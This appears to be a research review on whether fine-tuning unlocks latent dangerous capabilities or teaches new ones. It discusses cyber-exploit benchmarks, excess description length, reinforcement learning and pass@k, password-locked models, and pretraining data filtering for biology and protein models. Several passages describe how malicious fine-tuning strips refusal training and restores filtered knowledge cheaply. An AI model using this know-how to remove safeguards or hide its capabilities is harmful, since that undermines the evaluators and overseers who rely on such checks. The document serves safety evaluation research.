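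Scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, depend heavily on the scoring method. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release, did so in 56. Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark because it gives credit for partial progress and combines what the model achieved over three runs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also gives partial credit and counts the best of three attempts, and Vonk reports CAISI's score as 61.1%. An evaluator who compared GLM-5.2's 24.4% with GLM-5.3's 12% would wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse.

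### Why the two cases differ

Additional training barely improved gpt-oss's cybersecurity performance but greatly improved GLM-5.3's, probably partly because Z.ai did a different kind of training. That training improved GLM-5.3 at programming and long tasks generally, as its 21-point rise on DeepSWE suggests. These skills are close to the ones gpt-oss lacked when it mismanaged its time or gave up too early. Practising on 264 hacking challenges, as gpt-oss did, could improve an agent's hacking techniques without making it more persistent or better organised.

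The models also started with different levels of cyber capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found it comparable to leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.2 could already find most of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym and exploit a few in ExploitGym, so reinforcement learning on a model at its level would have had successes to reward. gpt-oss had no successes on the cyber ranges without hints.

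GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, an earlier pair of models from the same company, also share a base model, and evidence from them supports the idea that later training can make a large difference. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus at finding software flaws and concluded that post-training mattered more than a model's architecture.

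Neither case shows what Wallace and colleagues' attacker could do with a newer model. Z.ai is one of the few organisations that can train a leading model from scratch, which Wallace and colleagues explicitly assumed their attacker could not do. The gpt-oss result might also not hold if the same attacker started from GLM-5.3. In tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These scenarios differ from the ranges on which gpt-oss scored zero, but GLM-5.3's successes suggest that someone fine-tuning it would have successful attacks to reward from the start.

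Sources also disagree about how directly Z.ai trained the model for hacking. In the model card, the company calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as post-training grew. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts could be true if the model practised finding flaws and its ability to exploit them came as a surprise. Z.ai's own scores fit this explanation, since the gain was modest on CyberGym and much larger on the exploitation tests. The difference matters to a developer who hopes to limit dangerous capability by leaving hacking tasks out of the training data, which would achieve little if general programming practice produced most of the gain.

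### What a controlled experiment would add

A comparison of two releases cannot settle that question, because too much changed between them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on programming, long tasks and cybersecurity together, and also added safety training. It describes the software and settings for GLM-5.3's cybersecurity tests in detail but does not state whether GLM-5.2 was tested with the same ones, so part of the difference could come from scaffolding or time limits. Refusals are a less likely explanation, because a model that refused most hacking tasks could not have scored 77.2% on CyberGym, but refusals on some of the harder exploitation tasks could have lowered GLM-5.2's score.

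If Z.ai's account is correct, the release comparison rules out better pretraining as the cause of the gain. Successive models often differ in both their pretraining and their later training, so evaluators cannot tell which stage was responsible. The comparison does not show whether the later training taught GLM-5.3 new skills or made it better at using knowledge that GLM-5.2 already had.

An experimenter could train two copies of GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, using the same amount of compute for each, one on hacking tasks and the other on ordinary programming. After checking both copies and the original for refusals, the experimenter would test all three with the same tools, time limits and number of attempts. If the original solved 3% of the exploitation tasks, the programming copy 9% and the hacking copy 12%, general training would account for 6 points of the hacking copy's 9-point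 gain and the hacking content for the other 3. The programming copy plays the same role as the textbook control in the chemistry study by Kaunismaa and colleagues.

The experiment would need several runs of each kind, because a 3-point difference could come from the random seed. It would also need a large test, because with 100 tasks, as in Anthropic's binary exploitation set, 9% and 12% are only three tasks apart. The main obstacle is cost, since each run would have to be long enough to improve a model that has already been trained extensively. The gpt-oss study came closer to this design by testing one model before and after a known fine-tune, but the cybersecurity gain it found was too small to divide.

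### Pre-release tests in 2026

Developers and governments have tested other open-weight models before their weights became public, but testing a model as its developer supplies it gives only a starting score. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the British and American institutes' tests of a Moonshot model that was available from 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July. Eleven days is enough to run existing benchmarks but leaves little time to collect specialised data, fine-tune several versions and test them all. A government that wanted a worst-case estimate would therefore probably need access to the weights well before the public launch.

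Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A news report by Baptista and Chen lists the protections Z.ai said it had added, including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring. The training to reject malicious tasks stays in the weights, but further fine-tuning can undo it. The model card reports no malicious fine-tune, so it doesn't estimate how much more capable fine-tuning could make GLM-5.3 after its release.

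## Telling unlocked ability from newly taught ability

The comparison of GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 left open whether training had taught new skills or improved the use of old ones. The same question applies to the 6 points that fine-tuning added in the ladder of scores, and it can't be settled by comparing accuracy before and after training. Suppose two models each get 50% of a set of yes/no questions right before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards. One may have already encoded the relevant facts and needed to learn only what the task was, while the other had to learn the facts as well, and so took more information from the training data. Several research groups have tried to measure how much information a model takes from the data in this way. Most of their experiments use a pretrained checkpoint as the base model rather than a finished assistant.

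### Excess description length

A language model gives a probability to each possible answer, and its *loss* is lower when it gives the correct answer a higher probability. If that probability is *p*, the loss in bits is −log₂ *p*, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and 93% gives about 0.1 bits. The unit comes from data compression. Someone with a copy of the model could store the correct answer in about that many bits, because a more predictable answer needs a shorter code. Training software often reports loss in *nats*, which an evaluator can convert to bits by dividing by 0.693.

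Donoway and colleagues use this link to define *excess description length* (EDL), the number of bits of generalizable information that a model absorbs from its training data. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of the base model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She uses the model's predictions to compress the first answer and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on it in the same way, and they repeat this for every question. Bob ends up with all the answers and an exact copy of Alice's fine-tuned model, although she never sent him any weights.

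Some of the bits Alice sent describe details that even the fine-tuned model cannot predict. To leave those out, Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new questions:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example *i* just before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of training examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on test examples from the same source. Only the first pass through the data counts towards the sum. Later passes can still raise EDL by lowering *L*, if the model learns more from examples it has already seen.

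Two hypothetical fine-tunes both reduce the loss from 1 bit per example, equivalent to a coin flip on a yes/no question, to 0.1 bits. In the quick one, the loss is 1 bit on each of the first 5 examples and 0.1 bits on each of the other 95, for a total of 14.5 bits. The finished model's loss on 100 new examples would total 10 bits, so EDL is 4.5 bits. In the slow one, the loss falls evenly over 10,000 examples, averaging 0.55 bits each and totaling 5,500 bits. Subtracting the finished model's 1,000 bits for 10,000 new examples leaves an EDL of about 4,500 bits. The slow fine-tune absorbed a thousand times as much information, although both started and ended at the same loss.

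A single EDL value can still mislead. If the slow fine-tune had stopped after 100 examples, its loss would have fallen only to 0.991 bits and its EDL would have been 0.45 bits, a tenth of the quick one's. It would have absorbed very little because it had hardly learned anything. The pattern becomes clear when the evaluator repeats the calculation with different amounts of data:

| Training examples | Quick: total EDL | Quick: EDL per example | Slow: total EDL | Slow: EDL per example |
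|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 bits | 0.045 | 0.45 bits | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 bits | 0.0045 | 45 bits | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 bits | 0.00045 | 4,500 bits | 0.45 |

Donoway and colleagues predict that EDL per example falls steadily with more data when training elicits a latent capability, but rises at first when training teaches a new one. Locked models roughly fit the first pattern, because a few demonstrations often restored most of their hidden performance on tasks with long answers.

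The rise in teaching does not last. In the comparison with collecting a set of cards, a learner has to see *K* separate concepts, and knowing a concept reduces the loss on its examples by *Δ* bits. Total EDL is then approximately

EDL ≈ *KΔ* × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) × e^(−*n*/*K*)]

With 100 concepts, EDL per example peaks at about 179 examples, when the learner has seen roughly 83% of the concepts. After that, most new examples repeat concepts it has already seen, and total EDL levels off at *KΔ*. An evaluator who tests only very large datasets could therefore miss the rise in EDL per example and mistake teaching for elicitation.

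A reader might expect from the name "description length" that EDL also measures the size of the change to the model's weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a similar result for a close relative of EDL, which subtracts the finished model's loss on the training examples instead of its loss on new ones. This quantity is an upper limit on the length of a description of the trained weights, provided the code for describing them suits the weights that the training procedure tends to produce.

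### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In a preview of the experiments, Donoway and colleagues list the models as Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. The predicted patterns appeared across models and tasks. Reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude less information through elicitation than through teaching. In many cases, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance.

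These results are more convincing because the researchers also created a latent ability themselves, rather than only guessing which abilities were latent. They taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, before measuring EDL on the target task. This prior training reduced the information the model needed by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. The target task was the same, so the model's prior knowledge must have caused the shift.

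In another control, the researchers shuffled the correct answers among the training examples, and EDL fell almost to zero. On a four-option question with a random answer, a well-calibrated model has a loss of 2 bits both before and after training. Training may make it memorise the answers it has seen, but that doesn't help with new questions. The control shows that EDL doesn't simply measure how much training took place. An evaluator could easily repeat it with a hazardous dataset. A clearly positive EDL on shuffled answers would point to a mistake in the calculation or a leak between the training and test sets.

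The experiments also measured how much information a small adapter can hold before it does noticeably worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with 131,000 parameters, like the one described at the start, that would be roughly 1,300 to 13,000 bits for elicitation and over 131,000 for teaching. Donoway and colleagues consider the theoretical basis for these limits an open question. All the tasks were ordinary, so the limits are a poor basis for classifying a fine-tune on hazardous material.

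### Training only a few parameters

Researchers can also cap the amount of information directly by training very few of a model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The result held across model families, sizes and task types, including for reasoning models.

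If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 200 bytes, about two or three lines of plain text. That is far too little to contain a new field of knowledge, so most of the ability behind the recovered performance must already have been in the frozen weights. The other half of the gap is harder to interpret. Full fine-tuning may have taught the model something new, or a few random parameters may be an inefficient way to draw out what it already knew. The share recovered fits a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of parameters increases, so there is no obvious point at which elicitation stops and teaching begins.

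*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller update. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, in a version of Qwen2.5 that had about 7.6 billion parameters and was already trained to follow instructions. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, compared with 83% after supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that a supervised example makes the model fit every word of a demonstration, including irrelevant details, whereas a pass/fail reward supplies at most 1 bit per attempt, nearly all of it relevant.

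The size of that gain depends on which baseline is correct. The paper's text gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76%, but one of its tables gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% as the score of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. With the higher baseline, the gain shrinks from 15 points to about 3. The results across six mathematics tests are more persuasive. The average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% when training adjusted the whole model, so the 13-parameter update produced about two thirds of the gain from full training. Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models. Morris and colleagues note that this may be because Qwen had seen similar problems during pretraining, which would make the gain a clear case of elicitation.

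The size of a fine-tuning update may not show how much knowledge the base model lacked. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) tested a version of this idea by compressing trained adapters to find the smallest file that preserved 90% of the improvement in loss. Adapters trained on more varied material generally needed larger files, as expected. However, preserving the gain from a mathematics dataset took 0.41 bits per adapter value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics. If file size measured missing knowledge, the specialised model should have needed the smaller file. The comparison is imperfect because each figure is based on 90% of that model's own gain, and the result also depends on the compression method.

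The same study found that a fine-tune can contain a gain that doesn't show in its score. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that had correct final answers but worked reasoning taken from other problems. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%, then rose to 82.9% when they heavily compressed the same adapter. Much of the improvement came from shrinking the update, which had changed the model too much. If a published adapter makes a model worse, an evaluator should therefore also test it at reduced strength before concluding that it added nothing.

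### Where EDL can mislead

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the model and data. Suppose the quick fine-tune used a lower learning rate, so each update was smaller and it needed 50 examples instead of 5 to reach a loss of 0.1 bits. Its EDL would rise from 4.5 to 45 bits even though the base model is the same. Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the procedure fixed when comparing values. For a worst-case estimate, it also makes sense to try several procedures and report the lowest EDL among those that reach a given test loss, since an attacker can choose an efficient procedure.

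Small EDL values are hard to measure with large datasets, because the formula multiplies any error in the final test loss by *n*. If the test loss has a standard error of 0.01 bits, EDL has an error of about 1 bit with 100 training examples and about 100 bits with 10,000. An error of 100 bits would obscure the quick fine-tune's 4.5 bits. EDL can also be negative, either by chance or because too much training has made the model worse on new examples. Repeating the calculation with the training examples in different orders gives some idea of the uncertainty.

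Learning the required format can look like acquiring an ability. A model that can produce every answer but assigns a low probability to starting with "The answer is" will have a high loss on those words until it has trained on a few examples. If learning the phrase adds 20 bits of EDL, that is more than four times the EDL of the quick fine-tune. Format learning can also distort the pattern across dataset sizes, since EDL per example may drop while the model learns the format and rise later as it acquires the ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend calculating the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format first.

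A low EDL doesn't guarantee that an ability was latent, either. A few bits can indicate which existing skill applies, but they can also supply a missing fact. For example, a model might be able to carry out every step of a calculation but not know a four-digit constant it needs. Learning the constant takes about 13 bits, after which the model gets every question right. This looks like elicitation, although the training data supplied something essential that the model lacked. If a model lacks only one short piece of information needed for a dangerous task, the EDL of adding it will be trivially small, even though the addition makes the task possible.

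Rare skills cause a related problem, because EDL averages over the whole test distribution. If 1% of the questions require a skill, and learning it reduces the loss on them by 1 bit, the average loss falls by 0.01 bits. Over 10,000 training examples, the skill can add at most about 100 bits to EDL, which would be easy to overlook beside the slow fine-tune's 4,500 bits. That 1% could be the dangerous part of an otherwise ordinary biology dataset. An evaluator who suspects this can calculate EDL separately for those questions, if there are enough of them.

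Many dangerous-capability tests don't have answers that suit the EDL calculation. A correct laboratory procedure can be worded in thousands of ways, and the loss on any one version depends partly on how well the model predicts its phrasing. In the chemistry study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, an EDL calculated over the full training text would have mixed chemistry with the stronger model's writing style. Reinforcement learning has no fixed answers to compress, and Donoway and colleagues say their framework would need further development to cover it. The framework therefore can't divide the gain from the reinforcement learning that Wallace and colleagues used on gpt-oss into unlocked and newly taught ability. An outside evaluator also can't calculate EDL from a published model's final weights alone, because the sum requires the loss before each update. They would need the original training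 data to repeat the fine-tune.

### Whether the base model could already reach the behaviour

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* uses the criterion of whether training only makes the model more reliable at behaviours it could already produce or expands the range of behaviours it can produce. This criterion also applies to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. In that case, the ideal result of training gives an answer *y* the probability

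*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *p*₀(*y*) is the base model's probability for the answer, *R*(*y*) is the reward, *β* sets the strength of the penalty and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and *β* is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the success rate rises from 0.1% to about 96%. The score gain is enormous, yet the model gives no answer that it couldn't have given before. If the base model's chance had been one in a trillion, the same training would have left it at about one in 45 million, and in practice training would probably never have come across a correct answer to reward.

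The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't make an impossible answer possible. But a language model gives almost every sequence of words at least a tiny probability, so if elicitation meant producing any answer that was already possible, nearly everything would count. The paper instead considers what a model can produce with a limited number of attempts and limited search and training, and calls this the model's *accessible support*.

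Some behaviours are common in the base model's answers, and training only makes them steadier. Others are rare but show up with repeated sampling, as in the example with one success in 1,000. A third group requires a long series of steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 36% of attempts. Training can improve the success rate of each step by rewarding intermediate steps, keeping promising partial solutions or using feedback from tools. The paper counts this as creating a capability, even though the model could already perform every step. Finally, some behaviours are out of reach unless the model gets new information from outside.

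These distinctions are useful for the multi-stage cyberattacks in the previous section, where a model that could manage each stage might still never complete the whole sequence. But they depend heavily on the evaluator's sampling budget. A behaviour that appears once in 5,000 attempts is probably outside the accessible support for an evaluator who samples 100 times, but inside it for one who samples 100,000 times. The paper presents accessible support as a diagnostic concept and doesn't offer a single way to measure it. An evaluator who uses it should state the number of attempts, the prompts, the tools and how they recognised success.

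Classifying a change as elicitation or creation in this sense does not show how useful it is to an attacker. If software can check whether each exploit attempt works, a success rate of one in 1,000 may already be enough, and training adds mostly convenience. In biology, someone with little expertise may be unable to recognise the one good answer among 1,000. Training that makes the good answer the usual one could then matter a great deal, even if the base model already had the knowledge.

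### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers have applied the idea of reachable behaviour to reasoning models by comparing pass@k at large values of *k*. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) used mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with many attempts the base models caught up and then solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended that range.

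An invented example shows how the curves can cross. In a set of 100 problems, a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 and no chance of solving the other 20. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 60 of the problems on every attempt but can't solve the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 8 on average and the trained model solves 60. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves almost all of its 80 and the trained model still solves 60.

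Liu and colleagues (2025) found a different result in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model outperformed the starting model over a wide range of *k*, and it solved some types of task on which the starting model never succeeded. The improvements were largest where the starting model was weak. Where it was already strong, especially in mathematics, longer training sometimes did little to widen the range of problems the model could solve, or even narrowed it.

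Both findings can be right. Short training on problems that a model sometimes solves has plenty of successes to reinforce, as the formula predicts. Longer training on varied tasks gives the model time to build on its own improvements, so it starts to find, first rarely and then often, solutions that were once far out of its reach. An evaluator therefore can't infer from these findings what a particular fine-tune did, but has good reason to compare both versions at several values of *k* instead of assuming that reinforcement learning only elicits existing ability.

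Pass@k can overstate or understate what the base model can already do. Some of the model's successes may be lucky guesses, as on multiple-choice tests. For example, answers on the AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random answers to a problem would include the right one 63% of the time. An evaluator should therefore check the reasoning in a sample of the rare successes, or use tasks that can't be solved by guessing, such as writing working code.

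Failures are even less conclusive. If a model fails a task 1,000 times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success is about 0.3% per independent attempt, so 10,000 attempts could still be expected to produce up to 30 successes. Ten times as many failures would lower the limit tenfold, but no finite number would bring it to zero. The limit also applies only to that prompt and sampling method, as locked models show. Zero successes in a large sample are good evidence that a behaviour is rare under the tested conditions, but only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

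### A difference in kind or in degree

Donoway and colleagues describe elicitation and teaching as qualitatively different, and the experiments in *Bits That Count* support this distinction in clear cases. As data increases, EDL per token moves in opposite directions for elicitation and teaching, and teaching a skill beforehand reverses the pattern. Their card-collecting model also allows for intermediate cases. In it, the total information a fine-tune must supply is proportional to the number of missing concepts, so a base model that already knows 90 of 100 concepts needs a tenth as much as one that knows none. A real base model will often know part of a hazardous field, so fine-tuning will elicit some abilities and teach others.

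*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the same distance without assuming two categories. Its measure is the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen score. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter, and its length counts everything except the model itself and standard software libraries. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the pretrained OLMo3-32B's score on GSM8K from at most 29.6% to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes brought the score to 78.4%.

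The distance also changed greatly with the target score and the stage of training. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developer's later training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits raised the score little. Some of that reduction in length may have come from including GSM8K's training problems in the later training. All the lengths are upper limits, since the researchers may have missed shorter programs.

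Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled point at which to stop calling an adaptation "superficial", so they report the whole curve of score against program length. The same approach would suit dangerous capabilities. Suppose a base model that doesn't refuse requests needs 5,000 bits of training information to score 40% on a hazardous test, and 5 million bits to score 46%. A developer could conclude that almost anyone with a few good examples could reach 40%, while the last 6 points require a thousand times as much information. The developer wouldn't have to decide exactly where elicitation ends.

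## Models trained without the hazardous data

The methods described so far infer what a base model knew from its answers or from how quickly it learns. Researchers can also control what a model knows by removing text about a hazardous field from the pretraining data and training a model from scratch on the rest. If this *filtered model* never learned the field, any knowledge of the field it shows after fine-tuning must have come from the fine-tuning. A second model with the same design, trained on the unfiltered data, shows how much the filtered model would have known without the filtering.

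In the ladder of scores, fine-tuning raised the refusal-free base model from 31% to 46%, and the evaluator attributed 9 of those 15 points to latent ability and 6 to the fine-tune. If a filtered twin of the base model gained 6 points from the same fine-tuning data, that would fit the attribution. A gain of 15 points would mean the fine-tuning data alone could explain the whole rise. The comparison is approximate because a model that already knows part of a field may learn the rest more easily.

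### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents about areas of biology that could help someone develop a biological threat.

Their filter had two stages. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then classified the flagged ones by their meaning. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The "strong" version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main pretraining data. The "weak" version did the same for the main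 data but used the classifier in a final phase of training on higher-quality text, where it deleted about 5% of documents, compared with 9% for the strong version.

The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, both as multiple choice and in a *cloze* form that doesn't show the model the options. They stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the public multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, so even this model was not an expert. The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze questions, with no apparent loss on general tests. On multiple choice, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with a post-training safeguard called Circuit Breaking, which Hofstätter and colleagues had used to strengthen their locked models.

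O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than the others. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards, which fine-tuning had typically undone within several hundred steps.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which may be the paper's most useful experiment for attribution. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores. The filtered models did not improve, which indicates that the articles taught little of the relevant biology and that the circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge. Without the filtered models, an evaluator could not have ruled out that the articles contained the answers.

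The filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this, but every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A filtered model is therefore a good control for stored knowledge only if the test and its tools don't provide the facts.

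### Protein and genome models

A protein language model is trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary language, and learns to predict missing building blocks in a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter they applied to the pretraining data removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

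At every model size, filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Its effect grew with model size. The researchers also asked the models to rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but only by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

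Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning smaller models cost less. The estimate excludes finding the sequences, although most of the relevant data is public. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

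Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had earlier tested a data filter that a developer used in practice. They applied their new set of tests, BioRiskEval, to Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences whose training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning on viral sequences for 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 processor-hours, raised the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and measured mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, says that even a correlation of about 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse.

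Wei and colleagues also extracted predictions from Evo 2 without fine-tuning it. They used a *probe*, a simple formula that here predicted the effect of a mutation from the numbers inside one of the model's layers. The best probe reached a correlation of 0.159, almost the same as after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that Evo 2's hidden layers already contained relevant knowledge despite the filtering.

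The probe was itself trained on 5,600 measured mutations, so some of its success could have come from those examples. To check, Wei and colleagues ran the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no training on genetic sequences. Evo 2's correlation was 52.8% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. Roughly two thirds of the probe's performance therefore required no training on genomes. The remaining third is better evidence of knowledge inside Evo 2, but that knowledge could have come from general patterns in the genomes that the developers kept. No unfiltered version of Evo 2 was available to help show how much the filter had removed, so Wei and colleagues used an unfiltered protein model as their reference.

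Filtering might protect these specialised models less than it protects language models, for three reasons. The missing sequences are mostly public and already in a form the model can train on, whereas someone retraining a language model has to find suitable text and check it. Related viruses also have similar sequences, so learning some of them helps with others, whereas two facts about laboratory work may be unrelated. Finally, specialised models tend to be smaller, so each training step takes less compute. However, language models have their own weakness, which is that they can read the missing facts in a prompt.

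### What relearning cost measures

A filtered model's *relearning cost* is the amount of fine-tuning it needs to match its unfiltered twin, expressed in tokens, steps or money. The language models and protein models are closer on this measure than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50, less than restoring their own largest model. O'Brien and colleagues emphasise resistance because they compare filtering with other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "not durable" because they compare the cost of undoing it with an attacker's budget. In the latest Singapore research agenda, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe careful filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, which can be true even if removing it costs $50.

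These figures include only the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. If so, data accounts for nearly all of the cost of relearning, and that cost falls to almost nothing once somebody publishes a suitable dataset.

Comparing filtered models with *unlearned* ones, which were trained further to forget a subject, shows how the measure can help with attribution. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. An unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to reach the original level, while models that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 million with a narrow filter and 92 million with a broad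 one. The unlearned model relearned about seven times faster, which suggests that much of its knowledge had survived.

The absolute numbers are much harder to interpret. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, and their largest filtered model caught up after only 0.1 million tokens. The following table compares how much fine-tuning relearning took in four studies. The figure for *Deep Ignorance* is the length of the whole fine-tuning run, which Maiwald and colleagues treat as the point of recovery.

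| Study | Size of filtered model | What fine-tuning had to restore | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | Predicting medical articles | 0.1 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Predicting biology articles | 85 to 92 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Answering biology questions | up to 305 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | up to 3 billion parameters | Predicting viral proteins | up to 1.4 billion |

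A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as one book, which is too short to contain the medical knowledge in a web-scale dataset. The model probably learned mostly the style and vocabulary of medical articles, which is enough to predict them better. Excess description length has the same problem, since it also counts learning an answer format. Learning style is less likely to raise scores on a test with specific questions, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

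Relearning can also take more training without any change in how much data the model was missing. Glarou and Jaggi trained another version on the filtered data, but at regular intervals they also trained it to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. It needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone. Missing data can't explain that difference, since neither model had ordinary training on the medical documents. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed in short training runs on the *Deep Ignorance* models that the unfiltered model can be made slower to relearn than the filtered one while giving the same answers at the start. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that information is absent.

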